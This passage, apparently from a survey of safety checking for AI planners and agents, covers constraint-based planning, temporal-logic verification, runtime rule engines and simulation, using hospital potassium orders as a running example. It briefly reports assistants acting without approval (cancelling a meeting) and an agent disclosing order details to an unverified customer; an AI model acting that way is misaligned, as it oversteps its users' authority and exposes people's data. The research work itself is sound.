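The symbol ∨ means "or", so every f must either be on a backup tape or still be a file. Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex. Deletion would mean paper.tex is no longer a file, so the test returns "paper.tex is not on tape". The planner can't disavow this effect, because the file exists at the start, and can't confront it, because deleting a file always removes it. It can evade the effect by copying paper.tex to tape first. Otherwise it must refuse to delete the file and find space elsewhere.

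A similar constraint for the potassium order would be:

dont-disturb(¬ordered(o, p) ∨ normal.creatinine(p))

The planner may not add a potassium order to a patient's record unless the patient has a recent normal creatinine. Suppose it considers ordering 30 mEq for a patient whose potassium is 3.2, and the test returns "no recent normal creatinine". If the record contains a normal result from this morning, the planner can avoid the violation without extra work and add the order.

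If there is no creatinine result, the planner can't disavow the effect, because the order is new, or confront it, because sending the order always puts it in the record. To evade, it would need an action that makes the creatinine normal. A blood test doesn't qualify because it can come back abnormal, whereas a backup reliably puts a file on tape. The planner must therefore refuse, unless its designers have wrongly specified that a blood test always gives a normal result. A better agent would request the test, wait for the result, and plan again.

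The constraint names each order because, in the disavow step, the planner can disavow an effect that is already true. Suppose the constraint recorded only that a patient has *some* potassium order, and another doctor had already ordered potassium for a patient with failing kidneys. The planner would disavow the effect of a second order and add another dose.

### What the test costs

Each test takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of facts the action can change and *c* is the number of basic statements in the constraint. An action with five effects needs about 20 comparisons against a constraint with four statements, and about 10 against the potassium constraint, which has two.

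The test can be too cautious when the planner has not yet decided which file or patient an action will affect. It is still sound, but the planner may miss a safe plan. Weld and Etzioni believed that correcting this would take exponential time in the worst case.

The formula also leaves out the number of plans that the planner must consider. Refusing an action can speed up the search by removing some possibilities, but it can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or even to search forever. Traditional planners can be slow on large problems. Fan and colleagues gave two of them five minutes for each of 48 block-stacking problems. One solved 22 and the other solved 13. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, solved all 48 in an average of 102 seconds.

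### Cleaning up afterwards

The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the user's goal without considering tidiness, then adds clean-up goals for whatever the plan would leave changed. The planner drops any clean-up goal it can't achieve and tries the next, so it may leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided. Weld and Etzioni had not seen this happen in the cases they investigated, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible. Many medical actions can't be undone, so restore is better suited to a hospital agent's paperwork than to its drug orders.

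In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) measure how much a plan disrupts its surroundings by counting the facts that differ between its start and its end. In their example, a truck starts at C and has to deliver two packages. Two equally short plans do this, but one ends with the truck at A and leaves 6 facts changed, while the other returns it to C and leaves 4 changed.

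They offer two ways to minimise this number along with the plan's cost. The "lazy" version counts the changes after the plan has reached its goal, which is accurate but gives the planner no guidance during the search. The "eager" version adds a penalty with each action, which guides the search but can overcount because it also penalises changes that the plan later reverses. Both versions weight every fact equally, so for hazardous work somebody would still have to specify which changes are dangerous.

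### What breaks in a hospital

Weld and Etzioni assumed, as was usual in planning research at the time, that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that its actions have entirely predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. They called for later work to weaken these assumptions, none of which holds in a hospital.

The patient's record is incomplete and sometimes wrong. It may show an outdated potassium level or omit a supplement the patient takes at home. The planner would then apply its constraint correctly, but to the wrong facts. Missing facts are a particular problem because a planner that assumes complete knowledge cannot represent that something hasn't been measured.

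Effects vary between patients too. A patient who vomits may absorb less potassium than the benchmark's formula assumes, and one with failing kidneys may retain more. The planner also treats each action as an indivisible step, but a patient's condition can change halfway through a six-hour drip.

Finally, a safe plan can become dangerous after the agent makes it, even if the agent has made no mistake. A second doctor may order potassium, or the patient's kidneys may worsen before a nurse gives the tablets. The agent therefore has to check again shortly before it acts.

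### Should the agent stop other people's mistakes?

Asimov's law also says that a robot may not, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni called an agent "vigilant" if it prevents people from harming themselves, as when a computer asks whether you really want to delete all your files. They suggested adding a name to each constraint to show whose actions it covers. With "self", the agent would watch only its own actions. With "Sam", it would also try to prevent Sam's violations, and with "everyone", it would try to prevent anybody's.

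But they had serious doubts about this, because the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do. It might undo something someone wanted, or tidy up while someone was still working. They also expected users to find vigilance extremely annoying. And an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

In a hospital, an agent might notice that a doctor has ordered potassium for a patient with failing kidneys. Saying nothing would be hard to defend, but cancelling the order would be risky because the doctor may know something that isn't in the record, such as a plan for dialysis that afternoon. Warning the doctor seems better, provided the agent doesn't warn so often that doctors stop reading the warnings.

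### Planning with uncertain effects and human input

In 2001, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe replied to the call to arms with *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe extended the method in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in a journal in 2002) and described its use in an office at the University of Southern California. Software assistants there rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered people to give talks. An early version learned from examples when to act alone, and if its user didn't answer a question within five minutes, it acted anyway. One assistant wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, and another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

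The new version used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each state, and the reward for the result. The agent uses this model to compute a policy, which specifies what to do in every state. Asking the user is one of the actions, and the model includes a penalty for asking and the chance that nobody answers.

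Users could add constraints that forbid a state, forbid an action in a given state, require the agent to reach a state, or require it to take an action. For example, some users forbade their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime. Under an acceptable policy, the agent has probability 0 of doing anything forbidden and probability 1 of doing what the user requires.

The agent works backwards from forbidden states and actions. If every action in a state is forbidden, the state becomes forbidden too, and so does any earlier action that might lead to it. Suppose a hospital forbids the state in which a patient's potassium is too high. The agent can't order potassium while the patient's kidney function is unknown, because the order could lead to that state. It can still request a creatinine test or ask a doctor, and a normal result may make the order permissible. The policy can respond to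 the test result, which Weld and Etzioni's planner had to know in advance.

The agent ranks policies first by whether they avoid everything forbidden, then by how many requirements they meet, and then by expected reward. The extra computation grows only in proportion to the number of constraints. Unlike dont-disturb constraints, these constraints can conflict, because a user may require something that another constraint forbids. The agent then obeys the prohibition and can notify the user.

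Scerri and colleagues proved that the method obeys the constraints whenever that is possible, but the proof assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. Requiring the probability of harm to be exactly zero is also too strict for medicine. Almost any dose of potassium has some tiny chance of raising the patient's level too far, so with a realistic model the method would rule out almost every order. Designers would have to permit a small risk and weigh it against the harm of delay.

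From June to December 2000, ten people used the assistants for nearly 700 meetings. The new version never repeated the earlier serious mistakes, but the constraints may not be the reason, because the new model also included a large penalty for wrongly cancelling a meeting. The model had 2,800 states for each meeting, and a model of a patient could need far more. It also relied on users' answers being correct, which is more dangerous when the question is about a drug.

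### Building constraints into a language model's plans

A language model writes a plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a program can enforce constraints during the writing. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, do this by changing the probability of each possible next token:

new probability ∝ model's probability × chance that the whole plan will satisfy the constraints

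The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A second, much simpler model estimates the chance of a valid plan, which is exactly zero if none can follow. The language model therefore can't choose a token that makes the constraints impossible to satisfy. When asked to put dishes in a dishwasher, the unconstrained model tries to do so with the door shut. With *Meta-Ctrl*, it opens the door first, much as the 1994 planner would copy a file before deleting it.

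Tracking both the text and the state of the world in one step would have required 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task. *Meta-Ctrl* reduced this to less than 2 gigabytes by checking the format token by token and the meaning action by action. On its own, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, completed none of 100 simulated household tasks, and only 1% of its plans could run from start to finish. Enforcing the correct format alone left that share at 1%. With *Meta-Ctrl*, every plan could run and 47% completed the task.

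If the program proves that no plan can satisfy the constraints, it enforces only the format and lets the model write a plan anyway. That may be acceptable in a simulated kitchen, but a medical agent should refuse instead.

Other systems restrict the planner's choices. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) removes forbidden actions before a search considers them. In *SafeRun* (2026), a planner for running, the language model can only call a fixed program that calculates the plan, so every plan meets the safety requirements written into that program.

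Training can also make a language model less likely to propose unsafe plans. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) selected training problems in which a constraint ruled out the obvious plan but left a safe alternative. In one type, a robot had to tighten one nut before another. After training on plans without constraints, a small model reached its goal in 17.5% of test problems, and 80% of those plans were unsafe. After training on the selected problems, it reached its goal in 59.5%, and 0.8% of those plans were unsafe.

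The team then had three small models write their own plans and rewarded them according to a verifier's verdict. After this training, the small models solved between 70.5% and 76% of the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, two much larger models without this training, solved 26.5% and 31%. None of the models could write out its reasoning first, which may have held back the larger ones. The larger models' plans seldom counted as unsafe, but this is weak evidence that they were safe, because most failed an earlier test of whether the robot could carry out the actions at all.

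Training does not guarantee safety. The models that Fan and colleagues trained still broke a safety constraint in up to 8% of plans, depending on the model, the type of task and the format of the problem. Xu and colleagues therefore kept the verifier in use after training. In 30 trials with a real robot arm, the verifier accepted 19 plans from the fully trained model. The arm completed 14 of them, and the other five failed because it placed blocks imprecisely or could not reach the top of the stack. The constraints covered neither problem.

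## Checking a finished plan against formal constraints

Even a well-trained planner sometimes proposes something dangerous. If the agent finishes its plan before acting, a separate program can either prove that the whole plan obeys a safety constraint or find the step that breaks it. The program needs both the plan and the constraint in mathematical form.

### A plan as a sequence of states

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of the field, define a plan as a finite sequence of actions, each paired with the state of the world just before it. A state can be as simple as a list of which basic statements are true. The resulting sequence of states is called a trace. Take the constraint "no potassium order without a laboratory result from the last 24 hours". It needs only two statements:

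- **order**: the agent orders potassium at this step.
- **fresh**: the record holds a potassium result from blood drawn in the last 24 hours.

Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Amir Pnueli proposed it for computing in 1977, for sequences that never end. In 2013 Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi defined a version for finite sequences, which suits plans because plans end. The main operators are:

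- **X** *a* (next): there is a next step, and *a* is true at it.
- **F** *a* (eventually): *a* is true now or at some later step.
- **G** *a* (always): *a* is true now and at every later step.
- *a* **U** *b* (until): *b* is true now or at some later step, and *a* is true at every step before that.

The potassium constraint becomes:

G(order → fresh)

The arrow means "if … then". An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

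Suppose it is Friday and the patient's last potassium result, 3.2, is from Monday. Only one of the two plans requests a new blood test before ordering.

| Plan | Step | Action | order | fresh | order → fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With test | 0 | Read the record | false | false | true |
| | 1 | Request a blood test | false | false | true |
| | 2 | Read the new result | false | true | true |
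| | 3 | Order 30 mEq | true | true | true |
| | 4 | Read the order back | false | true | true |
| Without test | 0 | Read the record | false | false | true |
| | 1 | Order 30 mEq | true | false | **false** |
| | 2 | Read the order back | false | false | true |

The first plan passes because the last column is true at all five steps. At four of them the agent orders nothing, so the if-then statement is automatically true. The statement is also true at step 3 because the agent has a fresh result. The second plan fails at step 1, and nothing the agent does later can repair it, because G requires the statement to be true at every step. The checker can send the number of the failed step back to the planner.

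The agent has not carried out either plan yet, so "fresh" at step 2 is a prediction. If the laboratory loses the sample, the agent has to check again before it orders.

The logic counts steps, not hours, so an ordinary program has to work out from the record's timestamps whether a result is fresh. A similar formula can easily fail to require a fresh result for each order. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) uses a version of the logic with operators for the past, including "once", which means "now or at some earlier step". A rule that every order needs a result "once" would accept Monday's result and pass the dangerous plan. The formula ¬order U fresh, or "no order until there is a fresh result", stops the dangerous plan, but it allows any number of orders after the first fresh result, even days later.

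Checking one plan against one formula takes little computation. *Mimicking Behaviors in Separated Domains* (2022) explains that every formula in this logic has a matching finite automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. For the potassium constraint, the automaton needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "violated", and it reads the plan once from start to finish.

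Finding out whether any plan could satisfy a set of rules is much harder than checking a finished plan, but designers need to do it in case the rules contradict each other. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) gives the complexity of this problem as PSPACE-complete, which means that known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Limiting the length of the plan makes the problem NP-complete, which is easier in theory but can still be slow to solve.

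### Model checking, theorem proving and rule engines

Real plans usually branch. The new potassium result may be low, normal or high, and the creatinine may be normal, raised or missing, which already gives nine situations. There are three main ways to deal with this:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | No path through the model breaks the constraint | Each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states | To the end of every branch in the model |
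| Theorem proving | The constraint follows from the stated assumptions, for every value they allow | Somebody has to state the assumptions precisely and find a proof | As far as the theorem reaches, with no fixed limit |
| Rule engine at the moment of action | The next action breaks no rule, given what has happened so far | Often only milliseconds per rule | Usually one action |

A model checker explores every state the model allows. Twenty yes-or-no facts can produce about a million states (2²⁰), and 40 can produce about a trillion. Dantas and colleagues report that the verified systems in their review had 5 to 30 actions per plan, and they found no study that used model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

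Someone also has to build the formal model. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) uses a language model to turn a plan written in English into a graph of states, and the plan's expected behaviour into temporal logic. A model checker then tests whether the graph satisfies the logic. With GPT-5, the method scored 96.3% on a simplified planning benchmark, measured by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. But as Dantas and colleagues point out, nobody verified that the graphs meant the same as the plans.

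Checking is faster when the agent follows a fixed workflow. The review describes AgentProof, a tool that extracts the workflow as a graph and checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval. AgentProof can't check a plan that the agent develops while carrying it out, and most agents now plan this way.

Theorem proving can cover infinitely many cases at once. The benchmark's dose formula, 10 × (3.5 − K) / 0.1, gives a higher dose as K falls, reaching 100 mEq when K is 2.5. A prover can establish that the formula never gives a patient more than 100 mEq when K is between 2.5 and 3.5, without testing each value. Writing proofs used to require scarce experts, but language models now write many of them. One system in the review, DafnyPro, proved that 86% of the programs in its benchmark were correct.

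*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied theorem proving to agents' workflows using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A language model first writes down what each step of the workflow needs (its preconditions) and what it should achieve (its postconditions). Lean then checks that earlier steps supply whatever later ones need. If a potassium order requires a normal creatinine result and no earlier step obtains one, the workflow fails the check.

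The proof assumes that the language model carries out each step correctly whenever the preconditions hold. This is a big assumption in a hospital, where a model that misreads a creatinine of 3.1 as 1.3 could issue a dangerous order even though the proof is valid. Wang and colleagues therefore added a check after each run to find the step that did not achieve its postconditions. They tested the system on two non-hazardous tasks, solving 50 hard software problems and answering 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed verification outperformed those that failed by an average of 11.94%, so verification seems to find badly designed workflows.

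A rule engine compares each action an agent proposes with the history so far. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which specialises in rules about order, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". In one test, a customer asked to return a camera, and an agent with a different safeguard disclosed the order's details without confirming who was asking. Agent-C's rule requires that the identity check succeeded, the order exists, and it belongs to that customer. A hospital could use the same rule to keep potassium out of the wrong patient's record. Before each action, a solver determines whether adding it to the history would break a rule. If so, the language model has to generate a different action.

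In shop and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks.

But an engine that checks only the next action can leave a patient worse off. Suppose the agent wants to switch a patient from a potassium drip to tablets. Stopping the drip breaks no rule, so the engine allows it. The engine then blocks the tablets because there is no creatinine result, and the patient gets no potassium. A check of the whole plan would have found the missing result before the agent stopped the drip.

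Designers can combine the methods. VeriGuard, a Google system in the review, proves properties of a policy in advance, then uses that policy to filter actions as they arise. Dantas and colleagues consider this the closest anyone has come to combining strong guarantees with plans made during operation, though someone still has to specify the policy beforehand.

### VerAct

Language models are good at proposing plans but unreliable at checking them, so it makes sense to have a program do the checking. *VerAct* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this arrangement. A language model proposes each action, and a symbolic checker decides whether the agent may take it. The checker applies explicit rules about matters such as medication limits, financial thresholds and prerequisite steps, and it always gives the same verdict on the same input.

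Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, VerAct succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint. Guardrails that relied on generated code succeeded 15.4% of the time. When language models did the verifying, performance fell by 41%, which Nguyen traces mainly to confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). A language model would be prone to both mistakes when checking a daily potassium limit, because it has to work out which doses fall within the last 24 hours and add them up, whereas a few lines of ordinary code can do this reliably.

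A checker that blocks every forbidden action should produce no violations of its own constraints, so the zero violations are unsurprising. The success rate is more informative because it shows that the agent usually found an allowed way to finish, though about 5,600 episodes failed.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* uses a similar division for robots. Its logic-based checker also returns the cause of the danger to the language model, so that the model can use it to repair the plan.

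### How many written rules a program can enforce

VerAct started with constraints that a program could test. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents to find out how often real rules can be tested this way. Of these benchmarks, 61% gave the agent no safety rules. Another 24% gave only general goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe".

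They then examined the rules for an airline agent, a voice assistant in a car, and the hospital-record agent in MedAgentBench. Programs could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. Simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it, were enough for 88 of those. The other five needed temporal logic or a way to track where information goes. So for many agents, a few simple checks that nobody has written yet may matter more than the more elaborate methods.

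The share was lowest in medicine, where programs could enforce 34 of 57 rules (60%). MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the team generated one with language models rather than having doctors write it. Some of the rules came from a small sample of the 5,138 candidate requirements that an automated version of STPA produced. Ten of the 34 enforceable rules also needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dose units for each drug. A program would need this kind of knowledge to stop an order for 300 mEq.

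The team implemented 23 of the medical rules and tested them with GPT-5. The language model had the full policy in its instructions throughout.

| Tools given to the agent | Tasks with a violation | Violations when users tried to cause one | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General GET and POST requests | 39% | 78% | 64% |
| Eight purpose-built tools | 23% | 62% | 59% |
| The same eight tools with guardrails | 0% | 0% | 67% |

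Again, the zeros follow from the design and cover only the rules that the program enforces. Some rules concerned matters such as patients' authorisation, so a violation would not necessarily have hurt anyone. The last column matters more. The agent completed at least as many tasks with guardrails as without them, although people often fear that guardrails will stop agents from getting work done. The gain over the general requests could be chance, but the gain over the unguarded tools probably is not. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent can still complete its tasks because a blocked action returns an error message explaining the problem, so the agent can try something else.

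The rules that programs could not enforce concerned tone, made-up information, some fixed procedures, and common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. A program could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but this would frustrate a customer who asks for "money back for the delay". *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A program can test exactly whether an agent's transfers to one person exceed a daily cap, but only a fallible judge can decide whether an email contains personal information.

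Simple checks can also raise false alarms if their reference data has gaps. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a checker on 9,930 commands that an agent might type into a computer. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also stopped 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm came from the part that looked up a command's options in its help text, which was sometimes incomplete. The parts that checked the grammar and whether the program existed caught half of all the errors with no false alarms. In a hospital, a check that the patient exists should be similarly dependable, but the reliability of a check against a drug database will depend on how complete and accurate the database is.

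### A dry run in a nuclear waste store

An inspector may want to see a robot refuse a dangerous instruction before letting it near anything radioactive. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) presents a way to demonstrate this refusal without moving the robot.

The example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste in steel drums. It measures radiation at a series of waypoints, keeps a set distance from the drums, and avoids areas of high radiation where it can. A belief-desire-intention agent, a program that uses logic to represent its knowledge, long-term goals and current goals, makes the rover's high-level decisions. Tasks such as image recognition can use machine learning, but all the information goes through the central agent.

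Suppose the inspector asks why the rover can't go to Waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The dry run works like this:

1. A component called the Explainer sends the agent the instruction "go to Waypoint X", for evaluation only.
2. The agent looks for the matching plan and tries to select it.
3. The distance rule prevents the selection, and the agent returns the reason.
4. The Explainer tells the inspector that the map shows Waypoint X closer to a drum than the rules allow.

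Luckcuck and colleagues worked through the example on paper but did not build or test the design. They left implementation to later work, including the changes that would let an agent evaluate an instruction without acting on it. The idea would also suit hospitals, which could ask an agent to order potassium for a fictitious patient with failing kidneys.

A successful dry run shows only that the agent refuses one instruction in one situation. To cover other cases, Luckcuck and colleagues recommend model checking the agent's program before deployment. This doesn't slow the robot down, because the checking is finished before the robot starts work. A tool for this already exists for agents written in the Gwendolen language. It checks the code that the agent will run, which avoids the risk of errors in a separate model of the agent. Neither a dry run nor model checking protects against errors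 in the map, such as a drum marked in the wrong place.

### Translating written requirements into logic

All these methods depend on translating a requirement from English into a formula, which is probably the weakest step. Few people know both medicine and temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models, but these produce syntactically valid formulas much more reliably than correct ones.

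The review cites results from Planetarium, a benchmark that tests how well models translate descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planners. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

Newer models seem to do better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 real software requirements to six models, five times each. Of the 450 formulas, only two had incorrect syntax, but about a quarter were wrong. Accuracy on the first attempt ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. These results aren't directly comparable with Planetarium's, because the notation and problems were different.

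Even 83% is low for a set of safety rules. If each rule had an independent 83% chance of being translated correctly, the chance that ten rules were all correct would be about 16% (0.83¹⁰).

Some of the wrong formulas look convincing. One requirement allowed operators to override an automatic mode, except under two special conditions. GPT 5-mini's formula amounted to "if the automatic mode is on and neither condition applies, the system permits an override at the next step". When one of the conditions applies, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true even if the system permits an override, which the requirement prohibits in that case. The six models got this requirement right only 17% of the time.

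The potassium constraint can go wrong in the same way. If a language model reverses the arrow and writes G(fresh → order), the dangerous plan above passes, because it never has a fresh result and so the "if" part is false at every step. The safe plan fails at step 2, where the agent has a fresh result but has not yet ordered anything.

A false alarm like that would soon reveal the mistake. But if the model wrote "if there is a fresh result, the agent may order potassium", both plans would pass, and the mistake would be as hard to notice as a missing rule.

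A proof about the wrong statement gives false assurance. Even a flawless proof establishes only that the plan satisfies the formula, not that the formula means what the hospital intended, so a better prover would not help. Staff may also drop other precautions because the log records each plan as verified.

Automatic tests of the formula catch few of these errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a translator on more than 200,000 requirements and checked whether each formula could be both satisfied and violated. 86% of the formulas passed, but only 28% were equivalent to the correct one. The reversed potassium formula would also pass, because some plans satisfy it and others don't.

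People therefore have to check what the formulas mean. Quansah and Bonnah translate formulas back into English so that a doctor can compare the result with the original rule. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend drawing formulas as timelines and taking special care with if-then statements. Other systems ask the user about ambiguous wording or break a long requirement into smaller parts. These methods reduce errors, but Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10% across open-ended subjects.

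Designers could also keep a set of example plans with known verdicts and run every new formula on them. The two plans in the table would expose both faulty versions of the potassium rule. This method catches only mistakes that the examples cover, but a doctor can judge an example plan without knowing formal logic.

### How certain the findings are

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies. They assessed the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine that rates certainty as High, Moderate, Low or Very Low. Two claims reached Moderate. The other seven were Very Low, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

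Two claims are rated Moderate. The first is that language models write temporal logic with correct syntax more than 90% of the time. The second is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, which dates from 2024 and so covers none of today's models. The claims rated Very Low include the Planetarium figures and the 100% compliance of rule engines such as Agent-C. Most of these rest on one or two studies in narrow settings. Another Very Low claim, from a single study, is that fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both correctly and safely in most settings, even when up to 94% of unsafe actions were blocked.

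The ratings may be too high. Observational studies normally start at Low under GRADE, but the reviewers started every claim at High because benchmarks are more controlled than observational studies. They advise readers who prefer the stricter rule to lower each rating by one level, which would leave no claim above Low.

The review may also have missed relevant work. One person did the original screening. When three of the reviewers repeated the search in September, it returned only 13 of the 38 studies, along with 11 others that all three would have included. Ten of those 11 were already available when the first search was done.

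## Predicting what an action will do

Rules, even when correctly translated, apply only to an action's description, which for a drug order is the drug, dose, patient and time. A checker can instead predict the action's effects. An order for 30 mEq of potassium can satisfy every rule and still push the patient's potassium level too high, perhaps because a new heart drug makes the kidneys retain potassium. A checker that predicts this level needs only one limit, on the level itself, and that limit also covers combinations of causes that nobody listed. But the prediction has to account for each cause, so the designers still need the same knowledge to build a model of the patient.

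In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Winfield and Vanderelst contrast their robot, which simulates its options, with earlier designs that verified logical statements.

A checker can predict the outcome of an action in three ways. It can simulate one outcome, usually the most likely one, which is quick but misses unlikely accidents. It can calculate bounds on every outcome its model allows, which gives a guarantee but tends to block more actions. Or it can learn from many trial runs which actions end badly, which gives no guarantee but works even when nobody can write equations for the system.

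### A robot that tries out its options

Suppose a person is walking towards a hole and a robot is nearby. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, proposed that the robot simulate each of its possible moves and score the danger to itself and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Their example has four moves:

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
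|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If its choice makes no difference to the person, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move least dangerous to the person. Here that means bumping into them, because no other move prevents the fall. A rule against colliding with people would have forbidden this.

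To test the idea, the team used small wheeled robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot had the simulator. Another stood in for the person and could not detect the hole, but swerved when something got in its way. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the first robot used it every half second, so each round could cover 300 seconds of simulated time, enough to follow about 30 possible moves for 10 seconds each.

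On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one other robot was heading for the hole, the first robot left its route, blocked the other's path and rescued it every time. The paper doesn't give the number of runs for either test. The robot did much worse when two others headed for the hole at once. Over 33 runs, it rescued at least one of them in 19 (58%), including both in 3 (9%), and neither in the other 14. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, describes one of these failures as "really great dithering".

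The robot had predicted both falls but failed because it did not choose which one to prevent. The two dangers scored the same, so it tried to rescue both robots and reached neither. It succeeded in other runs because small differences in position or timing made one danger appear first. Even an arbitrary rule for breaking ties would probably have helped, since the robot never failed when it had only one other robot to rescue. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out such a rule because they thought the choice should rest on ethical grounds rather than engineering ones.

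Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, gave a simulated robot a rule for choosing which of two people to save first. The robot went to whoever was closer to danger, or to the last person on its list if they were equally close. Such a rule can prevent dithering, but in at least one run the robot still didn't have enough time to save the second person.

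The robot in the arena also relied on an external motion-tracking system for the positions of the other robots and on a laptop to run the simulator. The team had programmed the layout of the arena in advance, so the robot could not have responded to a change in it.

### Rehearsing a drive on Mars

A simulation can be much more thorough when the agent has time to wait for the result. A radio signal can take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop a rover that is about to get stuck. In 2009 the Spirit rover got stuck in soft sand and never got out.

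On December 8 and 10, 2025, the Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another world, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which leads the rover's operations. Claude, Anthropic's language model, analyzed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a path of waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a software replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

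Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers also reviewed the plans and made small changes. The drivers adjusted the route at one narrow corridor because photographs taken from the ground, which Claude had not had, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. In this account, the simulator played no part in the change. Like the dry run in the nuclear waste store, a simulation can miss a hazard that isn't on its map.

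Neither account mentions a bad plan that the digital twin stopped. The drives are therefore good evidence that a sound plan can pass such a check, but little evidence of how many dangerous plans it would catch.

### Allowing for everything other drivers might do

An autonomous car has to check its plan in a fraction of a second. Checking it against only the most likely future can miss accidents, because they often happen when somebody does something unlikely. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) therefore check each plan against everything that other road users could legally do. They aim for "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules.

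Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, explain how this works. The car repeats the following steps as it drives:

1. For every other road user, the checker calculates all the positions that the person or vehicle could legally occupy at each moment.
2. The planner proposes a path. This path only has to avoid the places where others will probably go.
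3. The checker finds the last point on the path from which the car could still escape a collision.
4. From that point, the checker plans a fallback path, by braking or swerving. The fallback has to avoid every position that the others could occupy, and end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as at a standstill in a suitable place.
5. If a fallback exists, the car may follow the new path as far as the escape point. If not, the car keeps to its previous plan, which ends in a fallback that is still available.

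The guarantee follows by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. From then on, it either has a new plan with a fallback or keeps the old plan and its fallback, so it always has a fallback, however bad the planner's proposals are.

One way to be sure of a fallback is to keep far enough behind the car in front. If that car can brake at least as hard as the agent's own, the minimum distance is:

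distance = v² / 2a − u² / 2b + v × t

Here v is the car's speed, a its braking rate and t its reaction time, while u and b are the speed and braking rate of the car in front. In the team's driving experiments, a was 4 m/s², b was 5 m/s² and t was 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the distance is 12.5 − 10 + 3 = 5.5 metres. The distance rises to 15.5 metres if the car in front has already stopped.

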